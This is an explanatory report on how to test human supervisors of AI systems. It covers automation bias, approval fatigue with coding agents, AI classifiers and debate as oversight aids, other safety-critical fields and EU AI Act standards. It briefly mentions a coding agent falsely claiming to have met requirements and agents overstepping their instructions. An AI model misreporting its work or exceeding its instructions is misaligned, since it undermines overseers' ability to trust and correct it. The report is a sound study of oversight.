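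| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, participants gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48, up from 35 with the old one. The published averages imply that the hit rate did not change, with participants recognising 13 of the 24 wrong answers using either display. The two extra correct verdicts therefore came from accepting correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display. People who missed an error also felt surer of themselves with the new display.

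Twelve people are too few to establish whether the new display improved accuracy or saved time. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, and the interval for the time saved also includes zero. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that those ticks contributed to the false confidence. A tester who asked users only whether the new display helped them would probably have approved it.

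### Approval fatigue

When a coding agent asks for permission too often, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that the person who grants permission is usually also the user, who wants the task finished.

The AI company Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. People may read plans more carefully than permission prompts, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

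An approval rate, like an override rate, does not show whether the decisions were right. It also leaves out actions the user is never asked to approve, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts.

Anthropic tested whether the approvals stopped dangerous commands by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually have run. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, an AI model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

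Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts by default. The testers had no project to lose, which may have made them careless, though they knew somebody was evaluating them. The experiment also gives no rate of needless blocks for the testers or the classifier. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Human reviewers sometimes succeed, as one did in 2026 by stopping an incident involving the UK AI Security Institute.

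If attention runs out, asking a person to review more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. Software gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends ("escalates") the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability is the probability that she stops a dangerous action:

Reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2

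Turan simulated a reviewer checking 125 actions, with three different capacities. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, but the share she stops falls to 60% by the 45th review and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
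|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part. Turan assumed the decline with fatigue and says the result follows from it. The formula also has no term for rest. He labelled the actions himself and counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous, a far higher share than a developer would meet at work. The best escalation rates in the table therefore don't show what rate a real office should choose.

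The result also depends on how well the software ranks the actions. If its scores were no better than chance, the extra actions would be as likely to be dangerous as the others, and reviewing each one would add at least a small chance of catching a dangerous action. Reviewing more actions does harm only when the extra ones are mostly safe and take reviewers' attention away from the dangerous ones.

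Testers in Anthropic's experiment did get worse as they saw more prompts, as the assumption predicts, but they started at about 17%, not near 100%. An organisation could measure how its own reviewers perform by planting errors at different points in a session and plotting the hit rate against the number of earlier prompts. It could then limit the number of prompts to what its reviewers can handle.

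### How much review does a system need?

Approval fatigue limits how much attention people can give, so it is useful to know how much each AI system requires. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of cases that a person must review for the person and the AI together to reach a set level of reliability.

In the paper's example, an agent audits hospital records. It answers questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. The hospital accepts answers above a confidence cut-off and sends the rest to a clinician. Using one set of cases, the evaluator looks for the cut-off that reaches the target and sends the fewest answers to a clinician. The evaluator then tests the same cut-off on new cases.

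Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 systems on 750 cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed a large difference in staff costs.

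This measure provides a lot of information about the AI and very little about the supervisor, because the calculation assumes how well reviewers perform. Suppose an agent gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right, and the 300 it is least confident about contain 150 of its 200 errors. If reviewers correct every error in those 300 and introduce no new ones, 950 tasks end up right. If they correct only 40% of the errors, close to the rate for silent errors in *Looks Fine to Me*, 860 end up right. The first group of reviewers would meet a 90% target, but the second would miss it even if they reviewed all 1,000 tasks, because only 880 would end up right.

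The review share is therefore meaningful only alongside a hit rate and a false-override rate measured at the proposed workload.

### When the supervisor does not know the answer

A developer who misses a silent error could often have found it with the right test. Some supervisors cannot find errors this way because the task is beyond their knowledge. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems in such cases.

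In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues tried an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more about a task than the participants but less than a group of experts. The participants use the model to answer as well as they can without help from the experts, who only score the answers at the end. In this experiment, the researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts. People who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided.

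The benefits office could do the same with new caseworkers and a language model that knows the disability regulations, using specialist lawyers as the experts. The method stops working once the model knows more than the lawyers, because nobody can score the result. The tester would then have to use questions whose answers somebody can verify in another way, or create a knowledge gap artificially, as some researchers have done by letting the AI read a text that the human judge cannot see.

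Researchers have used similar set-ups to test AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope each debater will expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent tests, with 507 human participants across five experiments. The questions concerned scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic.

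Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only left them guessing could have produced about half of their gain. Their final accuracy was still about nine points higher than that of the single-adviser group, but a supervisor who is right 57.6% of the time on questions with two possible answers is a weak safeguard.

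Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges voted and the researchers weighted the votes. It is less clear whether judges learned anything they could use elsewhere. On a related question that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues call this a transferable benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

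An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped. It raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser did not help. Results across other studies are mixed. Carro and colleagues note in their review that debate has tended to beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate has not consistently beaten judges who answered the question on their own.

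An AI critic is a simpler aid that points out possible flaws in another system's work. Critics have helped people find faults in summaries and code, but they also report faults that do not exist, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A benchmark for critics therefore needs plenty of correct work, to measure how often invented faults lead supervisors to reject it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges and concludes that it is hard to give useful help to people who can already see the answer of an AI that is usually right.

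These results may not last as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also describes experiments from 2025 in which AI systems supervised stronger ones in four kinds of game. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the gap widened.

### Testing a supervisor who has an AI aid

If supervisors will use an AI aid at work, the main test should include it, because the test has to measure the arrangement that will protect people. Gan and Gan's advice to test people without their checker as well still holds, but that test measures what they can do unaided. A full test has four conditions, all with comparable planted errors.

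| Condition | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| Supervisor with the aid | Whether the arrangement catches enough errors |
| Aid alone | Whether the supervisor adds anything |
| Supervisor alone | Whether the aid adds anything, and how she would cope if it failed |
| Supervisor with the aid giving wrong advice | Whether she can resist it |

Anthropic's experiment shows why the second condition matters. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked six that it had allowed. If a block by either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. That pair would pass a test with a pass mark of 85%, and the certifier would credit human supervision for the classifier's work.

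The last condition needs to include both errors the aid misses and false alarms it raises. The aid is likely to miss errors if it is not independent of the system it checks. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the coding agent to check its own code, which looks like verification but adds no independent judgement.

The pass mark should normally apply to the supervisor working with the aid, with a separate minimum for cases in which the aid is wrong. If her job includes taking over when the aid breaks down, as a radiologist's might, she should also have to pass without it. The office already knows that a supervisor who could never judge the task without help would fail an unaided test, so it should instead test whether she notices that the aid has failed and then stops the system or passes the work to somebody who can judge it.

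## How do other safety-critical fields test their supervisors?

Airports, medical device makers, carmakers and nuclear plants already have to show that people can use or watch a machine safely and step in when something goes wrong. Their rules contain four kinds of requirement:

- Design: what the product must have or do, such as a stop button that works.
- Process: what the organisation must do, such as limiting how long anyone watches a screen.
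- Performance: a result that people must achieve when somebody measures them, such as finding 16 of 20 planted errors.
- Qualification: what a person must know or hold before starting the job, such as a certificate.

An organisation can satisfy one kind and neglect another. A certified caseworker may still sit in front of a screen that hides the payslip.

### Airport screening

Bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage, so nobody can judge an airport screener by the number she finds. Threat image projection (TIP) software instead tests her during live work by planting the X-ray image of a fictional gun, knife or bomb in the image of a passenger's bag. She then sees a message that the threat was fictional if she flagged the bag, or that she missed it if she let the bag through.

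In the UK, the government approves the libraries of fictional threats. Operators should check with the manufacturer that each type of X-ray machine can use their chosen library, according to govdiff's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2023), a copy of the official page.

Each screener's reports give her hit rate, the number of fictional images she saw and her "non-TIP alarm rate", according to a newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre that promotes its own tool for analysing these data. The last figure covers alarms on bags with no fictional threat in them. It only roughly approximates a false-override rate, because some of those bags did deserve a search.

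The EU's detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). Under the 2015 text, a screener must pass a standardised image test before she starts work. At least every three years, she retakes the test and has her performance on the job evaluated. TIP scores can feed into that evaluation, and regular work with a large TIP library can count towards her recurrent training. The public text gives no numerical pass mark. A screener who fails to recertify in reasonable time, normally three months, loses her authorisation. The Commission amended the regulation again in 2025, including some measures on training and certification.

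The regulation also limits screening time. As CASRA explains, people who screen cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then stop for at least ten minutes. This rule applies regardless of a screener's skill, and an inspector can check compliance from a rota.

In 2005 the psychologists Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined how far TIP scores can be trusted and advised against judging individual screeners on small samples. They recommended pooling each person's data over time, using a large and representative image library, and allowing for differences in how hard items are to see. Suppose a screener catches 24 of 30 fictional threats in a month. Her hit rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 63% to 90%, so a monthly ranking of screeners would mostly reflect luck. If she catches 288 of 360 over a year, her hit rate is the same but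 the interval narrows to between 76% and 84%.

Pooling does not help with threats that are missing from the library. TIP may also train the people it tests, as the extra targets trained the students in the experiment by Becker and colleagues. Screeners tested with a library full of handguns could therefore score well and still be unprepared for an unfamiliar bomb. Authorities can partly check for this with covert tests, in which someone carries a mock weapon through the checkpoint.

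### Medical devices

A nurse who sets up an infusion pump has to enter the right dose, notice an alarm and know how to stop the flow. Regulators want the manufacturer to show that people like her can use the pump without making dangerous mistakes, but they don't test the nurse herself.

The international standard for the usability engineering of medical devices is IEC 62366-1, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. Under this process, the manufacturer describes the intended users, identifies situations in which a mistake could cause harm, tests and revises early versions, and then evaluates the finished product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a similar process in non-binding guidance. The current version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), was issued in August. It updated definitions and moved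 the advice on reports elsewhere but kept the same expectations for testing, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

The final test is called human factors validation. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains it in detail. Participants use the finished device in realistic conditions and perform every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. The manufacturer defines success on each task beforehand. Its employees should not take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or several days before the test, because people forget some of what they learn. Nobody may ask them to think aloud, since real users don't.

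The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If both nurses and patients will operate the pump, the test needs at least 30 people. The minimum of 15 comes from a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use software and then drew random samples from them. Samples of five people found 86% of the known problems on average, but one sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. The FDA acknowledges that the right number for any given device is very hard to calculate, because people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem.

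A test with 15 people can find many faults in a design, but it is too small to estimate how often a mistake will happen. If one user in ten makes a particular mistake, there is a 21% chance that none of the 15 will. Even if none of them does, the true rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. This is one reason the FDA does not ask for a numerical pass mark. The FDA also considers the probability of a use error very hard to determine in advance, so it gives more weight to how much harm the error could do.

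The other reason is that a rate does not show the manufacturer what to fix. After the test, an interviewer asks each participant about every error and every "close call", in which the participant made a mistake but recovered in time. The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which three people start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient, and later say that the options on the screen confused them. Two others, who made no error, say the same. A score of 12 out of 15 would have counted those two as successes and would not have shown that the screen was confusing. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and the problem disappears.

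In another of the FDA's examples, a device has given so many false alarms that a user ignores a warning that it is overheating. The first remedy the FDA suggests is to reduce the false alarms. Caseworkers could similarly learn to ignore software that marks too many harmless claims as suspicious.

If a serious error persists, the manufacturer must either change the design and retest the affected parts, or show that it cannot practically reduce the risk further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Promising more training without new test data is not enough, nor is promising to fix the problem in the next version. The FDA generally prefers design changes to instructions and training, which depend on the user's memory.

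There is no fixed schedule for repeating the test, but a change to the device leads to a new one if it affects critical tasks or creates unacceptable risks. The FDA also doesn't expect validation data with every application. Adrienne Lenz, who advises device companies at a law firm, writes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) that guidance from May 2026 lets manufacturers consider how complex the interface is, how well its existing safeguards work and whether it has a history of use when deciding whether to submit the data. Lenz warns that FDA reviewers may ask for the results anyway.

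### Driving automation

Two UN regulations cover systems that automate part of the driving. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and must keep watching. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which allow the driver to stop watching but require her to take over when the system signals her to.

Under both, an approval authority assesses the type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The driver takes no special test, but the car checks her whenever the system is active, which is the most frequent check in any of the four fields.

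UN Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Under the original text, if the driver looks away from the road at speeds above 10 km/h and doesn't look back, this triggers a sequence of responses from the car.

| Time since she looked away, at the latest | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asks her to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeats the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
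| 13 seconds | Tells her to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. A glance back must last at least 200 milliseconds to count, and the car must have a way of dealing with a driver who keeps looking away briefly. If the driver takes her hands off the wheel, the car must warn her within five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that her eyes are on the road. These time limits are the closest thing to a pass mark. The penalty for more than one forced stop is that the car must refuse to activate the system again until the next time she starts the engine.

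While countries were still negotiating the text, Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argued that the limits were not strict enough. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving which found that glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in five seconds. He still considered the rules a clear improvement on the earlier ones, which checked only for hands on the wheel and let a driver go without holding it for a minute. In some cars, the sensor registered a weight hung on the wheel as a driver's hands.

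Monitoring the eyes is harder to cheat, but it still measures gaze rather than attention. A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else would pass every check in the table. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) points out that current eye-tracking cannot detect this kind of distraction.

The rules are also becoming more permissive. Amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 (UN, 2025) cover cars that start a manoeuvre themselves or skip the hands-on request (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). The UN's vehicle forum adopted another series of amendments in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026), but these had not taken effect by early December.

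Regulation 157 requires less of the driver. She must be in her seat with her belt fastened, and the car must detect at least two signs within the past 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking or deliberate movement. When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand". If she does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has failed severely.

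The regulation allows drivers ten seconds to take over, but some may not be able to use that time well. A driver might grab the wheel after four seconds and still not have noticed the lorry beside her. The regulation therefore relies heavily on the fallback. A broader regulation on automated driving is on its way, but it cannot enter into force before 2027, because countries have six months to object under a procedure that the UN (2026) began on 28 July.

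### Nuclear control rooms

A new nuclear control room has to work for a whole crew, even when several things fail at once. In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff review how an applicant tested this, using the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, third revision, 2012). The main test in the model is integrated system validation, in which crews operate a simulator of the finished control room, with its equipment, software and procedures.

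The participants should resemble the people who will run the plant. The NRC suggests licensed operators instead of trainers or engineers, and wants them to vary in age, skill and experience. It excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews picked for their skill. The test covers minimum permitted, normal and maximum staffing. Participants train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios.

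The scenarios range from normal operation to accidents beyond what the plant was designed for. The simulator has to reproduce the control room's noise and lighting, and the delay before information reaches the screen. The testers must not have helped design the control room, though they may work for the same company. They balance the scenarios across crews and vary their order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because randomisation removes bias only when there are many crews.

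Before the test, the applicant has to name each measure, set the criterion for acceptable performance and explain where the criterion comes from. The NRC recognises four sources. The benefits office could use the same four to choose a hit rate:

| Source of the criterion | In a control room | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An engineering analysis of what safety demands | The hit rate needed to keep wrongful refusals below a set number |
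| Benchmark | One existing system already accepted as good enough | The hit rate with the previous software |
| Norm | Many earlier systems | Typical hit rates across comparable offices |
| Expert judgment | The opinion of specialists | A figure chosen by senior caseworkers |

The applicant also separates pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones. Suppose a scenario requires the crew to open a valve within eight minutes. The time they take could decide whether the design passes, while a workload questionnaire and a test of situation awareness help explain a slow result. If two measures of the same thing disagree, the applicant should find out why. The NRC also wants a margin of error, since performance may vary more in a real plant than in a simulator.

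When a crew fails a pass/fail criterion, the applicant records a "human engineering discrepancy" and has to resolve it before accepting the design. The applicant usually checks the solution with the same method that found the problem. It also assesses the combined effect of small discrepancies, because each may be tolerable alone. A later modification needs its own validation if it could change the operators' tasks or make them harder.

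NUREG-0711 is guidance rather than law, and the NRC's wider *Standard Review Plan* (2016) works in a similar way. Applicants do not have to comply with the plan, but they must identify where they depart from its acceptance criteria and show that their alternative is acceptable. Each operator also holds an individual licence and takes an operating test every year, so the crew must be shown to be competent even if the control room is well designed.

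The NRC tells applicants to record the limitations of even this test, such as the absence of conflicts between productivity and safety. A crew in a simulator loses no money by shutting down the reactor. Similarly, a caseworker in a test has no manager pressing her to shorten her queue.

### What each field regulates

| Field | Design | Process | Performance | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
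| Airport screening | Approved TIP libraries | 20-minute limit; recurrent training | TIP hit rates; image test | Certification, renewed at least every three years |
| Medical devices | Changes to the interface preferred over training | Risk analysis, testing and retesting | Success defined for each critical task, but no fixed error rate | Usually none specific to the device |
| Driving automation | Monitoring, warnings and a safe stop | Approval before sale | Time limits on inattention | Ordinary driving licence |
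| Nuclear control rooms | Alarms, displays and controls matched to the tasks | Independent validation team; scenarios chosen beforehand | Pass/fail criteria for crews in simulators | Individual operator licence |

Airports and nuclear plants focus most on testing people, because the same person works there for years on approved equipment. Medical devices and cars reach millions of users the manufacturer never meets, so their regulators concentrate on the product, and the UN regulations add a fallback for when the person fails. A company that sells benefits software to a hundred offices is in much the same position as a carmaker, but each office is more like an airport because it knows its staff and can test them.

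### What transfers to AI supervision

The validation methods for medical devices and control rooms transfer most easily to AI, because they don't depend on knowing how often accidents happen. A provider of benefits software could recruit 15 new and 15 experienced caseworkers, give them the same training customers would get, and interview them about every error and close call. If several approved a wrongful refusal because they never found the payslip, the provider would know to make payslips easier to find. The FDA's refusal to accept promised training as a remedy would also suit AI, because there is little evidence that training helps people catch wrong recommendations.

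But such a test can't establish a hit rate. A pump has a limited list of critical tasks, so watching 15 people perform each one reveals a lot. For a caseworker, "notice that this recommendation is wrong" is a single task with thousands of variations. The provider would do best to find and fix the faults in the screen first, then measure the hit rate in a test with many more errors.

TIP transfers only partly to AI because it depends on known threats. A handgun looks much the same on an X-ray as it did ten years ago, whereas an update can give the benefits software a new kind of error. A library of planted errors for AI would therefore need constant additions from real failures. Rules on working time transfer more easily. A limit on continuous review would suit people who approve an agent's commands, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session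 went on. The right limit may not be 20 minutes, and each organisation would have to find its own.

The sequence of warnings in a car could also work for a coding agent. If the developer does not answer, or approves ten commands in ten seconds, the agent could ask him to confirm what the next command does, and then pause. Whether the pause is safe depends on the work. A car standing still with its hazard lights on is usually less dangerous than a moving one whose driver is not responding, although stopping on a motorway carries risks too. Stopping an agent halfway can be worse than letting it finish, and a benefits office that suspends payments whenever its caseworkers are inattentive harms the families who depend on them. Before relying on a fallback, an organisation has to check that the fallback does less harm than carrying on.

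AI supervision largely lacks licensing. A screener can lose her certificate and a reactor operator his licence, so everyone understands the consequence of failing a test. No comparable licence exists for supervising benefits software or coding agents. A radiologist has a medical licence, but it doesn't show that he can catch a particular AI's errors. An employer can restrict what a supervisor may approve until she passes a retest, but another employer would not know that she had failed.

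The accident record is the hardest thing to reproduce for AI supervision. Mütze could object to the five-second limit because researchers had linked the length of a glance to crashes. Nobody has comparable data on how little time a caseworker can spend on a file, or how many approvals in a row a developer can give, before harm becomes more likely. Any such limit for AI supervision would at first rest on expert judgment, the last of the NRC's four sources. Harm is often slow to appear and hard to trace, so waiting for accidents would be a poor way to improve the limit. Close calls are more common, and an office could start recording them now, noting how long the caseworker had been working, what she looked at and what made her notice the error.

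## What do current laws and draft standards ask organisations to show?

Most of what the AI Act and its supporting documents require can be shown on paper or on a screen: instructions, training records, a named person in charge and a working stop button. A few of the documents call for tests with people. Neither the Act nor the comparable rules in the UK and California set a hit rate or other score that a supervisor must reach.

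### What the Commission ordered

CEN and CENELEC are drafting the oversight standard at the European Commission's request. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced a 2023 request that predated the final text of the Act. Its general rules require standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". "The caseworker finds 16 of 20 planted errors" would be such a criterion, but "oversight is adequate" would be too vague.

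The order's part on human oversight is two sentences long and requires only that the standard cover everything in Article 14. According to the order, this part also sets specific requirements for particular uses of AI, but it contains none. Under the part on accuracy, providers must choose and declare accuracy metrics, measure them reliably and validate them. For some kinds of system, the standards should also supply metrics with defined levels. A provider of benefits software may therefore have to declare that its recommendations are 95% accurate, without having to declare how many of the other 5% a caseworker catches.

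Two general rules in the order would let the drafters leave out a performance test. One allows specifications that describe a process. The other ties standards to the state of the art, defined as accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. An opponent of mandatory tests could point out that there is no agreed benchmark for people who supervise AI. A supporter could reply that airports and makers of medical devices have run comparable tests for years.

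In 2024, while the earlier order was in force, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published a more ambitious reading. Its brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, says standards should define how providers select, implement and test oversight measures. They should also set criteria for testing whether those measures prevent or minimise risk, "involving natural persons as required". Testing whether caseworkers notice a wrongful refusal requires people, for example, while an engineer can check a stop button alone. The brief does not call for one standard to prescribe measures for every system. It gives its authors' views, not the Commission's official position.

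The Act's risk management rules also support testing. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, says oversight is one of the risk controls that a provider must implement and verify under Article 9. The JRC brief adds that providers should use tests with suitable metrics and thresholds to show that risk controls work. If both are right, a provider that relies on caseworkers to catch wrongful refusals should have to test whether they do. The provider could object that Article 9 concerns tests of the AI system, not of its customers' staff, but it could still recruit similar people for the tests, as pump manufacturers recruit nurses.

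### The draft standard on human oversight

The drafters responded to the order with prEN 18229-3:2026 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). BSI, the British standards body, says on its page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* that the draft covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. In February 2026, VDE still expected part 1 of the series to cover oversight together with logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own part.

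DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The committee now has to deal with the comments. As of 21 October, the only harmonised standard published under the Act covered quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. CEN and CENELEC had by then missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission's order expires on 28 February 2027.

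DIN sells the draft for 105.20 euros or more but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings cover many of the problems that experiments and accidents have revealed.

The clause on risk management has a heading for "reaction timeframe", which concerns how the time to intervene compares with the time to harm. Another heading, "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", would apply to a coding agent that can delete a database in two seconds, before any developer could stop it. "Overload and conflict" is the heading closest to approval fatigue, and "review of oversight assignments" suggests that the assignment of supervisors is revisited over time.

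The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories:

- Retrospective review: for example, a manager who reads last quarter's refusals together.
- Alert-triggered intervention: for example, a developer who steps in when software flags a command.
- Continuous monitoring: for example, a developer who watches the agent's activity on a screen.

(The examples are illustrations, not the draft's own.) These are different jobs, so each category needs its own test.

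A separate clause covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and one of its headings is "limitations on residual risk". Without a limit, a provider could pass any amount of risk to its customers' staff and would have little reason to fix its software. The intervention functions (disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition") have their own headings. They match the last two abilities in Article 14(4), and a tester can check all four by using the controls.

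The most important heading for measurement is "testing for automation bias", which suggests that the drafters wanted to go beyond awareness. Both subclauses on automation bias begin on page 21, and so does the next clause, so awareness and testing together take up less than a page, while the rules on remote biometric identification run over three pages. Less than a page could hold a duty to test, or a reference to a method published elsewhere, but probably not rules on the number of errors, the participants and the scoring. The draft's only annex maps its clauses to the Act, so no annex contains a test protocol.

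None of the headings includes a pass mark, a hit rate or false overrides, although a clause could cover these under another name. A test for automation bias alone would not detect false overrides.

In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice had already recognised in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Families who lose a benefit, for example, have an interest in knowing what test, if any, the reviewer of their claim had to pass.

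### Why guidance alone cannot give a presumption of conformity

An international document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also in preparation. It is for all types of organisation and covers the whole life of an AI system. It extends an earlier specification on how people can control automated AI systems. The draft went to a 12-week ballot on 24 November 2025.

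As its title indicates, the document contains guidance. Documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot give a provider the presumption of conformity, as the JRC brief states. In standards, "shall" normally marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If a document contained the sentence "The provider should test whether caseworkers detect wrongful refusals", a provider that ran no test would not break any rule in the document. Because no product can fail to comply with a document that contains only recommendations, compliance is no reason to presume that a product meets Article 14.

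Under the European Commission's order, international standards must also be compatible with the Act before European standards can build on them. An international standard for quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and requested a new standard.

The result was EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process under the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The European Parliament Research briefing lists it as the only harmonised standard published so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a structured framework for governing AI and demonstrating conformity.

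EN 18286 gives the presumption of conformity only for the provider's quality management. Even if the benefits-software company followed the standard fully, it would still have to show separately that caseworkers can oversee its product effectively. If the Commission has cited no oversight standard by December 2027, the company will have to show this without any presumption of conformity.

### What the deployer has to do

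Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that employs the supervisor. The deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. VDE lists the deployer's other main duties as following the provider's instructions, carrying out the oversight measures, ensuring that the input data suit the system's purpose, and suspending use if a risk or malfunction arises.

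A benefits office could document most of this with certificates, job descriptions and a written procedure. Those documents wouldn't show that Clara, who is trained and has full authority, misses every error. "Support" may be the hardest requirement to meet, since an office that allows four minutes for a forty-page claim arguably does not support its caseworkers. The Act doesn't say how much time or help is enough.

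The duty to suspend use is stricter, but it helps only if somebody notices the problem. An office that tests its caseworkers and finds a hit rate of 20% has evidence of a risk and may have to act on it, whereas without the test it would have no such evidence. The Act therefore gives deployers a reason not to test, unless a standard, the provider's instructions or a regulator requires them to.

### Two people for a biometric match

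Article 14(5) is the Act's most concrete rule on supervisors. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted or banned people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can set this rule aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to somebody being detained.

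An inspector can check compliance from a log with two names, two times and two verdicts. How much protection the second person adds depends on how "separately" the two reach their verdicts. Suppose a football stadium uses face recognition to find banned supporters, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always follows it, the figure stays at 20%. Two people who work apart can still make the same mistake because both rely on the same poor photograph, so the true figure would probably be between 4% and 20%.

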